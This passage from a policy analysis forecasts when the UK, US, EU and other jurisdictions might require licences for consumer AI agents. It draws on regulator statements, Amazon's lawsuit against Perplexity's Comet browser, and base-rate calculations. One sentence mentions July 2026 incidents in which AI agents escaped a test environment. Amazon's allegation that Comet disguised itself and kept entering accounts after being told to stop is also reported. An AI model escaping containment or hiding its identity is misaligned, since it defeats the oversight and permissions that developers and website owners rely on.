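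The headings of that framework match problems Mills had described. Suppose a user tells an agent to spend up to £300 on a washing machine, and it spends £450. The bank needs to know that it is dealing with an agent (identity) and what the user allowed (authority). Someone must bear the loss (accountability), and the payment system must check the limit before the money moves (execution). Existing payment rules are designed for payments that a human approves, so they handle none of these problems well. Even if the framework solved all four, it might not settle who needs a licence.

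On 30 October the DRCF's four regulators published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), which explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents. This is the best date for Britain's official position, one year and nine months after Operator opened, because the March paper explored the subject only in general terms.

The regulators wrote to ministers on 16 November, setting out what they expected of firms launching these products (DRCF (2026)). They complained that firms' engagement with them "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore (2026), *Latest Agentic Score*). Loosemore, who writes about digital public services, pointed out that the government had published no position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. Such an agent might one day claim a benefit or renew a passport, which no financial licence would cover.

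In *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, the FCA told technology companies that calling themselves technology providers does not remove the need for authorisation, because Parliament decides which activities require it. Whether a firm needs a licence depends on what its agent does, according to Stan (2026) in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*. If the agent starts transactions, moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions, the firm must work out which of those activities need approval.

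*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists five kinds of activity that the FCA said may need authorisation. The table adds an example of each activity and the date British law began to cover it.

| Activity | What an agent might do | Covered since |
|---|---|---|
| Payment services | Tell the user's bank to pay a shop | January 2018, for firms that never hold the money |
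| Information services | Read the user's balances at several banks | January 2018, for account information |
| Credit broking | Introduce a shopper to a lender at the checkout | Consumer Credit Act 1974 |
| Financial advice | Recommend a particular fund or insurance policy | 2001 for investments; January 2005 for general insurance |
| Financial promotions | Show an investment offer that a firm has paid for | 2001; an unlicensed firm can publish one if a licensed firm approves it |

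All these duties are older than Operator, so in legal theory the regulatory lag is zero for an agent that clearly does something they cover, as it was for PayPal in some American states. The difficulty is deciding whether they cover a given agent. Sending an instruction to the user's bank, for example, fits the definition of payment initiation, but typing a saved card number into a shop's checkout page fits it less obviously.

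The FCA also warned that some products will need authorisation at launch and others will come to need it later. For example, an app might list savings rates in January and start moving users' money after a software update in June. It would need a licence from June. Earlier intermediaries changed too, but an agent's maker can add a new activity for every user overnight. The FCA therefore intends to keep assessing agent services as they change. It also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, technology companies and policymakers, but has given no date.

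The FCA left responsibility with firms that already have a licence and their senior managers, whoever supplied the AI. It asked these firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls. On 30 November it followed up with examples of good and poor practice and called for clear limits on agents (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

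Much of what agents do falls outside these rules. Britain does not require a licence to help someone buy a washing machine with their own money. Ordinary consumer law applies, and Karen Croxson of the CMA has stressed that businesses remain responsible for what their agents say and do (DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*). A shopping agent that does not deal with credit, insurance or bank accounts could therefore remain unlicensed indefinitely, like sites that compare flights or electronics.

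### Meta's Muse

Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK just as the FCA published its warning. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), also dated 24 November, the regulator's chief executive said the ICO had explained Meta's data protection duties to the company before the launch. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, which lets the ICO examine the technology and users' feedback as the product develops.

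The scheme resembles how Kenya's central bank handled M-Pesa's launch, watching the new service closely without licensing it. However, the central bank gave its consent before M-Pesa launched, while Muse did not need the ICO's consent. Because the scheme is voluntary, Meta can also presumably leave it, whereas a licensed firm must meet its licence conditions to keep trading.

If Muse recommends an insurance policy, shows a misleading price and mishandles personal data in a single conversation, the FCA, the CMA and the ICO each have a case. They coordinate through the DRCF, but the forum has no power to break a deadlock between them (Rijo, 2026, *DRCF*). They have published joint positions quickly so far, but agreeing on who should license an agent, if anyone, would be harder.

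### Senator Warner's draft law

The most detailed American proposal for agents came from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, in June 2026. His Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or AI AGENT Act, would create a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. The FTC would set standards, certified reviewers would check agents against them, and providers that passed would join the registry. Providers would owe users a duty to act in their interests, similar to a fiduciary's. In return, platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers would have to give vetted agents access.

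A robo-adviser must put its client first because it gives investment advice, but an agent choosing a hotel has no general legal duty to do the same, even if a hotel chain pays the company that made it. *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, notes that no rule requires companies to disclose these conflicts of interest, so users may never see the harm. The brief recommends a duty of loyalty for consumer agents, particularly in finance and healthcare.

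The registry would amount to a licence, as defined here, only if agents not on it were barred from operating. The draft ties vetting to access. If unlisted agents could still operate on websites that did not block them, the Act would create a strong incentive to register but no duty to hold a licence. The practical difference might be small, since a shopping agent that large retailers can turn away is of little use.

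In payments, the EU had already offered access in exchange for vetting. Its second Payment Services Directive created a licence for payment initiation firms and required banks to give them access to customers' accounts. Warner had tried a similar exchange in the ACCESS Act, which he and two other senators introduced in October 2019. The bill, which Congress never passed, would have let people appoint outside agents to manage their accounts on very large platforms and required those agents to register with the FTC.

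Warner published the AI AGENT Act as a discussion draft for comment, not a formal bill. It has not become law, and like other pending proposals it will have to start over in the new Congress. Democratic control improves its chances of a hearing, though the ACCESS Act failed even with Republican support.

### Amazon against Perplexity

While legislators discussed access, Amazon sued in federal court in California on 4 November 2025 to keep Perplexity's Comet browser out of its customers' accounts. Comet had a built-in agent that could log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things there. Amazon alleged that Comet disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and kept entering accounts after Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the anti-hacking statute, and a similar Californian law.

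Perplexity argued that an agent has the same rights as the user who sends it, so any customer who may shop on Amazon may have software do it for them. It also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising business, since an agent does not look at sponsored listings. Amazon replied that an outside service making purchases should identify itself and respect a shop's decision to allow it or not.

Amazon and Perplexity disagree over whether a user's permission is enough to let Comet into the user's Amazon account, or whether Amazon must also agree. In 2016 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against Power Ventures, a site that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. Its users had agreed to let it into their Facebook accounts, but the court held that this was not enough once Facebook had sent a letter demanding that it stop. Comet's position is similar because an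 Amazon account is also protected by a password. Perplexity could answer that Comet acts for one user at a time, on that user's own computer.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, finding that Amazon was likely to show that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The appeals court paused the order later that month. A preliminary injunction is a judgment about who will probably win, so it does not settle the law for other agents.

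The case matters for licensing even though no licensing authority took part. If Amazon's view prevails, the owner of each large website can decide which agents may enter, and the site's terms of use will work as a private permit system. In early 2026, for example, eBay changed its user agreement to forbid agents that buy without human review unless it has given permission. Since April 2025, Amazon has been testing its own agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other shops' websites. Newcomers that website owners turn away have a reason to want a public licence that gives them a right of entry, as payment initiation firms did when banks told customers not to share their login details.

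### The EU, China, Singapore and India

In the EU, payment law is most relevant to agents that pay, because the AI Act does not license agents. A firm that instructs banks for users may need a payment initiation licence. For most online payments, the payer must also prove their identity in two ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint, and approve a specific amount and recipient. This works for a person at a checkout page, but it works badly when a user asks an agent to buy a flight while they sleep if the price falls below €100, because nobody knows the airline or exact price before the user goes to bed.

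The EU has been rewriting those rules since June 2023. The Commission's proposals had no category for AI agents, which no company was then selling to the public. Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on 27 November 2025, by which time agents were on the market. The new regulation will apply no sooner than 18 months after it enters into force, which means 2028 at the earliest if it was adopted in the second half of 2026. A companion proposal on financial data would create a licence for firms that read customers' savings, pension and insurance records. An agent that gives advice could need this licence, but legislators were still negotiating the proposal in early 2026.

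China already requires something close to approval before launch. An agent that uses a generative model and is open to the public generally comes under the CAC's 2023 filing system. That system mainly covers the content a model might generate and doesn't test whether an agent shops well or honestly. Payments go through companies such as Alipay that hold payment licences. In China too, access to other companies' services has been the more disputed issue. In December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released an assistant built into a phone that could operate other companies' apps by reading the screen. Without a lawsuit or a regulator's order, WeChat and other apps restricted it within days, and ByteDance then stopped it from operating banking and payment apps.

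Singapore published guidance instead of rules. In January 2026 its media and technology regulator issued a voluntary governance framework for AI agents, a year after Operator opened and two months before the British joint paper. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can access, keep named people accountable, test and monitor agents, and tell users what they are responsible for. In November 2025 MAS had proposed guidelines on AI risks, including those from agents, for the financial firms it already supervises.

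In October 2025 the body that runs UPI, India's instant payment system, began a pilot with OpenAI and the payment company Razorpay that let people buy through ChatGPT. A user can set aside a sum for a particular merchant and approve it once, and the merchant can then take several payments up to that limit. This addresses the approval problem that European law creates. Licensed companies move the money, so the pilot did not require a decision on whether the agent's maker needs a licence.

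### Dates by jurisdiction

All delays in the table run from Operator's launch in January 2025. "Agent rule" means a binding rule written for agents that act for consumers.

| Jurisdiction | Official position | Agent rule adopted | Licence duty | First licence for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | October 2026 (1 year 9 months) | None by December 2026 | Existing financial licences from launch, where they fit (zero); none for agents as such (at least 1 year 10 months) | None |
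| US federal | March 2026, by a court and only on access to websites (1 year 1 month) | None by December 2026; draft published June 2026 | Existing adviser registration, where it fits (zero); none for agents as such (at least 1 year 10 months) | None |
| EU | Existing payment law | None by early 2026 | Existing payment licences, where they fit (zero); none for agents as such by early 2026 | None by early 2026 |
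| China | Existing rules on public AI services | None by early 2026 | Filing for public AI services since August 2023 (before launch); none for agents as such by early 2026 | None by early 2026 |
| Singapore | January 2026, voluntary framework (1 year) | None by early 2026 | Existing financial licences, where they fit (zero); none for agents as such by early 2026 | None by early 2026 |
| India | None by early 2026; pilot from October 2025 | None by early 2026 | Existing payment licences, held by the firms that move the money; none for agents as such by early 2026 | None by early 2026 |

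## Do the base rates support faster forecasts for AI agents?

The base rates support a fairly fast forecast for only one event, the first licensing requirement for AI agents in some country or state. The estimated chance of that happening by the end of 2029 is about 40 per cent. The same method gives 12 per cent for the UK, 14 per cent for the EU and 2 per cent for the US federal government, all lower than the unadjusted base rates.

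### Four questions

Nobody can score a forecast that agents will be "regulated", because people would disagree about whether it had come true. The four questions below share a deadline of 31 December 2029, just under five years after OpenAI opened Operator to the public. Each resolves when a duty takes effect, not when a government announces it or passes the law.

- Anywhere: does a national, state or provincial law forbid businesses to offer consumers an AI agent without a licence, registration or official approval? The law must single out agents.
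- UK: does an Act or order require FCA authorisation for something that providers of general-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT, could do without it on 1 December 2026?
- US: does a federal statute or rule require providers of consumer AI agents to register with a federal agency or obtain a licence from one?
- EU: does an EU law that names AI agents require their providers to register or obtain authorisation?

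Existing financial licences don't count, and neither do voluntary frameworks, disclosure duties or court orders about access to websites. China's filing system doesn't count because it covers public generative AI in general. Senator Warner's proposed registry would count only if the law barred unlisted agents from operating. A rule under Britain's Designated Activities Regime wouldn't count, because firms could follow it without being authorised.

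None of the four questions had resolved in the UK or at the US federal level by early December 2026. The EU, China, Singapore and India had no such duty in early 2026. If one of them or a smaller country has since added one, the first question has already resolved as yes.

### From base rates to probabilities

About 3.07 years remained until the deadline in early December 2026. With a constant hazard rate λ, the chance of a duty in that time is 1 − e^(−3.07λ).

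For the first question, the wait ends when any jurisdiction writes the first law for the business. That took 2.5 years for electronic money, 3.2 for ride-hailing, 5.3 for crypto exchanges and about 16 for insurance comparison sites, where the wait ended with the directive that named them. Robo-advisers have gone 16 years without a licence of their own. Across the five businesses, that makes four laws in 43 years of waiting.

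The UK figure is the earlier rate of six duties in 74.4 years, which excludes businesses that an older law already covered at launch. The EU figure adds payment initiation and crowdfunding to the same strict count, which gives five duties in about 68 years.

The US federal government has never written a registration duty specifically for online payment processors, robo-advisers or crypto exchanges, which have gone about 60 years in total without one. A rate of zero would imply that such a duty is impossible, so the calculation follows a common convention and counts half an event.

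| Question | Duties | Years waited | Rate per year | Chance by end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 4 | 43 | 0.093 | 25% |
| UK | 6 | 74.4 | 0.081 | 22% |
| US federal | 0 (counted as 0.5) | 60 | 0.008 | 3% |
| EU | 5 | 68 | 0.073 | 20% |

The wording of the first question affects the forecast more than any adjustment does. If the question also counted general rules that happened to cover agents, the comparable record would be four duties in 9.4 years, and the chance would be 73 per cent. Britain's Energy Independence Bill would create such a rule by requiring any business that helps arrange consumers' energy contracts to register, whether or not it uses AI.

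The next step is to adjust each rate for the factors that sped up or slowed earlier cases. A factor with moderate support multiplies or divides the rate by 1.5, and one with weak support by 1.2. These sizes are judgments. For comparison, the largest effect that DellaVigna and Kim measured among American states in the 2010s roughly doubled the odds of adoption.

The table does not include the only factor with strong support, a good fit with an existing licence. A good fit brings firms under existing law and does not create a new duty.

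| Factor | Anywhere | UK | US federal | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some regulators can act alone (moderate) | ×1.5 | | | |
| No suitable law already scheduled (moderate) | | ÷1.5 | | |
| Government reluctant to add rules (moderate) | | ÷1.5 | ÷1.5 | ÷1.5 |
| Public failure: the July 2026 incidents (weak) | ×1.2 | ×1.2 | ×1.2 | ×1.2 |
| Established firms complain (weak) | | ×1.2 | ×1.2 | |
| Many states could act first (weak) | ×1.2 | | | |
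| Business spans sectors (weak) | ÷1.2 | ÷1.2 | ÷1.2 | ÷1.2 |
| Combined multiplier | 1.8 | 0.53 | 0.8 | 0.67 |

The lack of a scheduled law weakens the case for a faster forecast only in the UK. The American base rate already reflects decades without one. EU legislators were still negotiating the financial data proposal in early 2026, so they could have added agents to it.

For the UK, the adjusted rate is 0.081 × 0.53, or 0.043 a year. Over 3.07 years, that gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.132), or 12 per cent. The ranges below come from applying the same multipliers to the 95 per cent confidence interval for each base rate.

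| Question | Adjusted rate per year | Chance by end of 2029 | Range | Chance by end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 0.167 | 40% | 13–73% | 57% |
| UK | 0.043 | 12% | 5–25% | 20% |
| US federal | 0.007 | 2% | 0–12% | 3% |
| EU | 0.049 | 14% | 5–30% | 22% |

A simpler count gives nearly the same answer for the UK. Five British businesses had neither an older law nor a scheduled one to cover them, and none faced a licence duty within five years of opening. The rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to avoid a forecast of zero, which turns none in five into one in seven, or 14 per cent.

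The 2029 figures for the UK and the EU are probably still too high, because a constant rate doesn't account for the time it takes to make a law. The UK's crypto licence is due to start four years after the Treasury published its plan. The EU's licensing duties started four years and three months after the proposal for crypto, and four and a half years after the proposal for payment initiation. At that pace, a duty starting by the end of 2029 needed a published proposal by the end of 2025. To meet that deadline, a government would have to amend an existing law, which can be much quicker than passing a new one.

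### Reasons to expect a licence sooner

The FCA's November list of activities showed that existing licences fit much of what agents do. Stan reported that the regulator also said it would, if needed, use its power to step in where firms offer regulated services without authorisation. An agent firm could therefore face a licence demand within months, without any new law.

But that would not resolve any of the four questions, and it makes a new licence less necessary. Robo-advisers, for example, fitted an old law well and never got a licence of their own. Existing law may also fit AI agents only loosely. According to Albu, the FCA acknowledged that the legal questions can be harder when a language model draws on personal context.

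Agents may also spread quickly. The FCA says companies are moving from testing them to deploying them, and that it is already talking to firms planning personal agents for British consumers. One in five adults in the Mills Review's survey was open to letting AI make decisions, but that measures willingness, not use. In earlier cases, growth in use did not reliably bring a licence sooner. PayPal's accounts, for example, multiplied almost 19 times in two years, and the states mostly dealt with it under laws they already had.

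The July 2026 incidents put AI agents on the front pages and led to subpoenas within three months. But they happened during developers' own tests, and no shopper lost money. Licensing consumer agents is a poor remedy for an escape from a test environment. A wave of unauthorised purchases would be a stronger reason to license them, though most governments did not follow Japan in licensing crypto exchanges after Mt. Gox collapsed.

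China's record is the best argument for faster forecasts. It had a working approval system for public chatbots eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release, and the CAC could extend that system to agents without going through the legislature. That possibility accounts for much of the gap between the first question and the other three. But the CAC is mainly concerned with what a model might publish, and a shopping agent publishes very little. China's central bank, which regulates payments, took more than six years to license Alipay.

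### Reasons to expect a longer wait

In the UK, those best placed to ask for a wider regulatory perimeter have not done so. Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) notes that the Mills Review called for a further study instead of recommending an extension now. In October, the FCA's head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

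New law can quickly override a regulator's view, as it did when British crypto exchanges had to register. But an EU directive imposed that duty, and Britain no longer has to follow new ones. The more realistic route is for the study that Mills recommended to find a gap in the rules, and for the Treasury to fill it. Even at the speed of the crypto regime, a new duty would not start until about 2031.

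The EU took only eight months to amend the AI Act to postpone some duties, including those for high-risk systems, which shows how fast it can change an existing law. Amending the Act again would be the quickest way to regulate agents by 2029, but the recent amendments mostly lightened or delayed its duties.

In the United States, President Trump opposes robust regulation, and both main drafts in Congress would override state AI laws. Much of the crypto exchange industry asked for a federal law, yet on 10 October 2026 traders on Polymarket, a prediction market, gave the Clarity Act only a 5 per cent chance of passing, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%* (2026). But Trump signed the GENIUS Act for stablecoins, and Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. Agent makers shut out by large websites also have a reason to support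 Warner's exchange of registration for access. These points justify a figure in the upper part of the American range, and about 5 per cent seems more reasonable than 2.

Finally, agents cross sectors. One conversation can cover a washing machine, a loan to pay for it and a new electricity tariff, and no single regulator is responsible for all three. Each regulator can license its own part, as the UK government plans for energy. That would protect customers in those sectors, but a government that does this may never create a general licence for agents. Sector licensing therefore eases the worry that agents will escape regulation, but it is a weak argument against the forecast of a long wait for a general licence.

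### Counting in users and in doublings

By December 2026, AI agents had gone about one year and ten months without a licence of their own, a short time compared with earlier intermediaries. The comparison looks different when measured by the number of people exposed instead of by time.

If PayPal grew steadily in the two years to March 2002, its customers held accounts for a combined total of about 10 million years. An AI agent can gain users faster, because its maker can add it to an app that millions already use. With 10 million users from the first day, it would match PayPal's two-year total in one year. If licensing took three years, its users' combined exposure over that period would be three times PayPal's two-year total.

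A third way to measure the lag is by how much the technology changes while the law stays the same. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double ten times in a three-year lag, a 1,024-fold increase. A time horizon of one hour at the start of the lag would grow to about six months of full-time work by the time the duty began.

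That figure depends heavily on the recent pace continuing. According to METR (2026), the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, it would double only about five times in three years, growing by a factor of about 35.

The 3.6-month doubling time estimate holds up fairly well. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, so a three-year lag would span 9 to 11 doublings. The time horizon estimates were less certain, and could be 2.3 times too high or too low. The reanalysis could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

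More fundamentally, the tests may not reflect ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the projected horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than projected.

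Most of METR's tasks also involve software. Buying a washing machine is already a short task, so ten more doublings in task length would make little difference to a single purchase. They would matter for an agent that manages a household's savings, debts and insurance for a year with little supervision, but that is a different product from anything Operator offered in 2025.

How much this weakens a law depends on how the law describes the business. The FCA's perimeter refers to activities such as arranging and advising, so it applies equally to an agent that works for ten minutes and one that works for a year. Technical standards of the kind Warner proposes would become outdated faster. If a standard took four years from proposal to taking effect, as the EU's crypto rules did, it would have been written 13 doublings before it applied.

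Measuring time in capability doublings makes regulators look slower, but it supports a forecast of earlier licensing only if regulators respond to capability instead of elapsed time. If the British hazard rate rose in proportion to the pace of doubling, which has gone from every 7 months to every 3.6 months, it would go from 0.043 to 0.084 a year, and the chance of a duty by the end of 2029 would rise from 12 to 23 per cent. This assumption cannot be tested on the older intermediaries, such as price comparison sites, because nobody measured their capability.

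### Published forecasts and their record

The closest published forecast of a licence duty concerns AI developers, not agents. Metaculus, a site that pools volunteers' predictions, opened *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) in May 2023, the day after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for licensing in Washington. The question covered the period to the end of 2025. People on the prediction market Manifold bet play money on the same question in *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models*. Neither the United States nor California introduced such a licence.

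Three other forecasts have clear outcomes. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* covered a binding federal AI law before 2026, but not executive orders, funding or rules under existing law. Good Judgment Open (2023) asked whether the EU would publish the AI Act before 25 May 2024. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked on Metaculus, in *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?*, whether the Act would cover general-purpose models. A sixth figure, for American regulation of AI development by the end of 2025, appears beside a related market in Manifold's *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models*. Its score in the table uses RAND's definition of regulation, which may differ from the market's own.

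The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US or California licence to train large models before 2026, Metaculus | 10% | No | 0.010 |
| The same, Manifold | 21% | No | 0.044 |
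| US regulation of AI development by end of 2025, Manifold | 41% | No | 0.168 |
| AI Act published before 25 May 2024, Good Judgment Open | 16% | No | 0.026 |
| Binding US AI law before 2026, RAND Forecasting Initiative | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| AI Act covers general-purpose models, RyanBeck and colleagues | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |

The two best scores are for final forecasts made shortly before the outcome was known, so they are weak evidence of foresight. In December, nearly everyone can predict that Congress will not pass a law by New Year. Metaculus's forecast on its licence question fell from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent as the deadline approached. Late forecasts of dates have the same problem. PhilippSchoenegger (2021) asked Metaculus users *When will the EU pass the AI Act?*, and their last estimate, 30 May 2024, was only nine days after the actual adoption. But Parliament and the governments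 had agreed the text months before that estimate.

The three American forecasts from before the final stage all overestimated the chance of regulation. They amount to little more than one observation, because the inaction of a single Congress explains most of the error. The base-rate method would have done better. Using only the 50 years of waiting up to May 2023, it gives a 3 per cent chance of a new federal duty by the end of 2025. But it gives no forecast for California's half of the question, and it would have scored worse if Congress had acted.

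Forecasts about 2026 have followed the same course. Kalshi runs a market on whether a US law regulating AI will pass before 2027. A law would count if it stopped AI products from "performing actions on the web", so the market covers agents directly. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* gave the price as 32 per cent early in the year, and ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* gave it as 17 per cent in early June. Only $31 had been traded in the previous day, so one person could have moved the price. BetaPoly's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* reported a price of 27 per cent for a similar Polymarket question, with about $98,000 traded. Congress had passed no general AI law by early December.

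Forecasts with later deadlines are far higher than the computed American figure. About 22 traders on Manifold gave a 44 per cent chance that by 2028 the US would require a licence to develop the most advanced models. In Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024* (2025), users gave a 25 per cent chance to a federal law, regulation or executive order requiring safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029.

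Part of the gap comes from a difference in definitions. An executive order would satisfy the Metaculus question, while a federal register of consumer agents almost certainly needs Congress. If one in five such safety mandates also created a register, the 25 per cent would fall to 5 per cent, which is within the computed range. The 44 per cent is harder to reconcile with the record, because it implies that Congress will soon license developers, and Congress has not managed to license crypto exchanges in more than 16 years.

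Loosely worded forecasting questions can also make regulators look faster than they are. A Manifold market on whether the EU AI Act would be formally enforced against a leading developer stood at 63 per cent with 11 traders. According to Manifold, the market's rules counted a formal request for information as enforcement, so the Commission's letters to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 might be enough to settle it without an investigation, a fine or any new duty.
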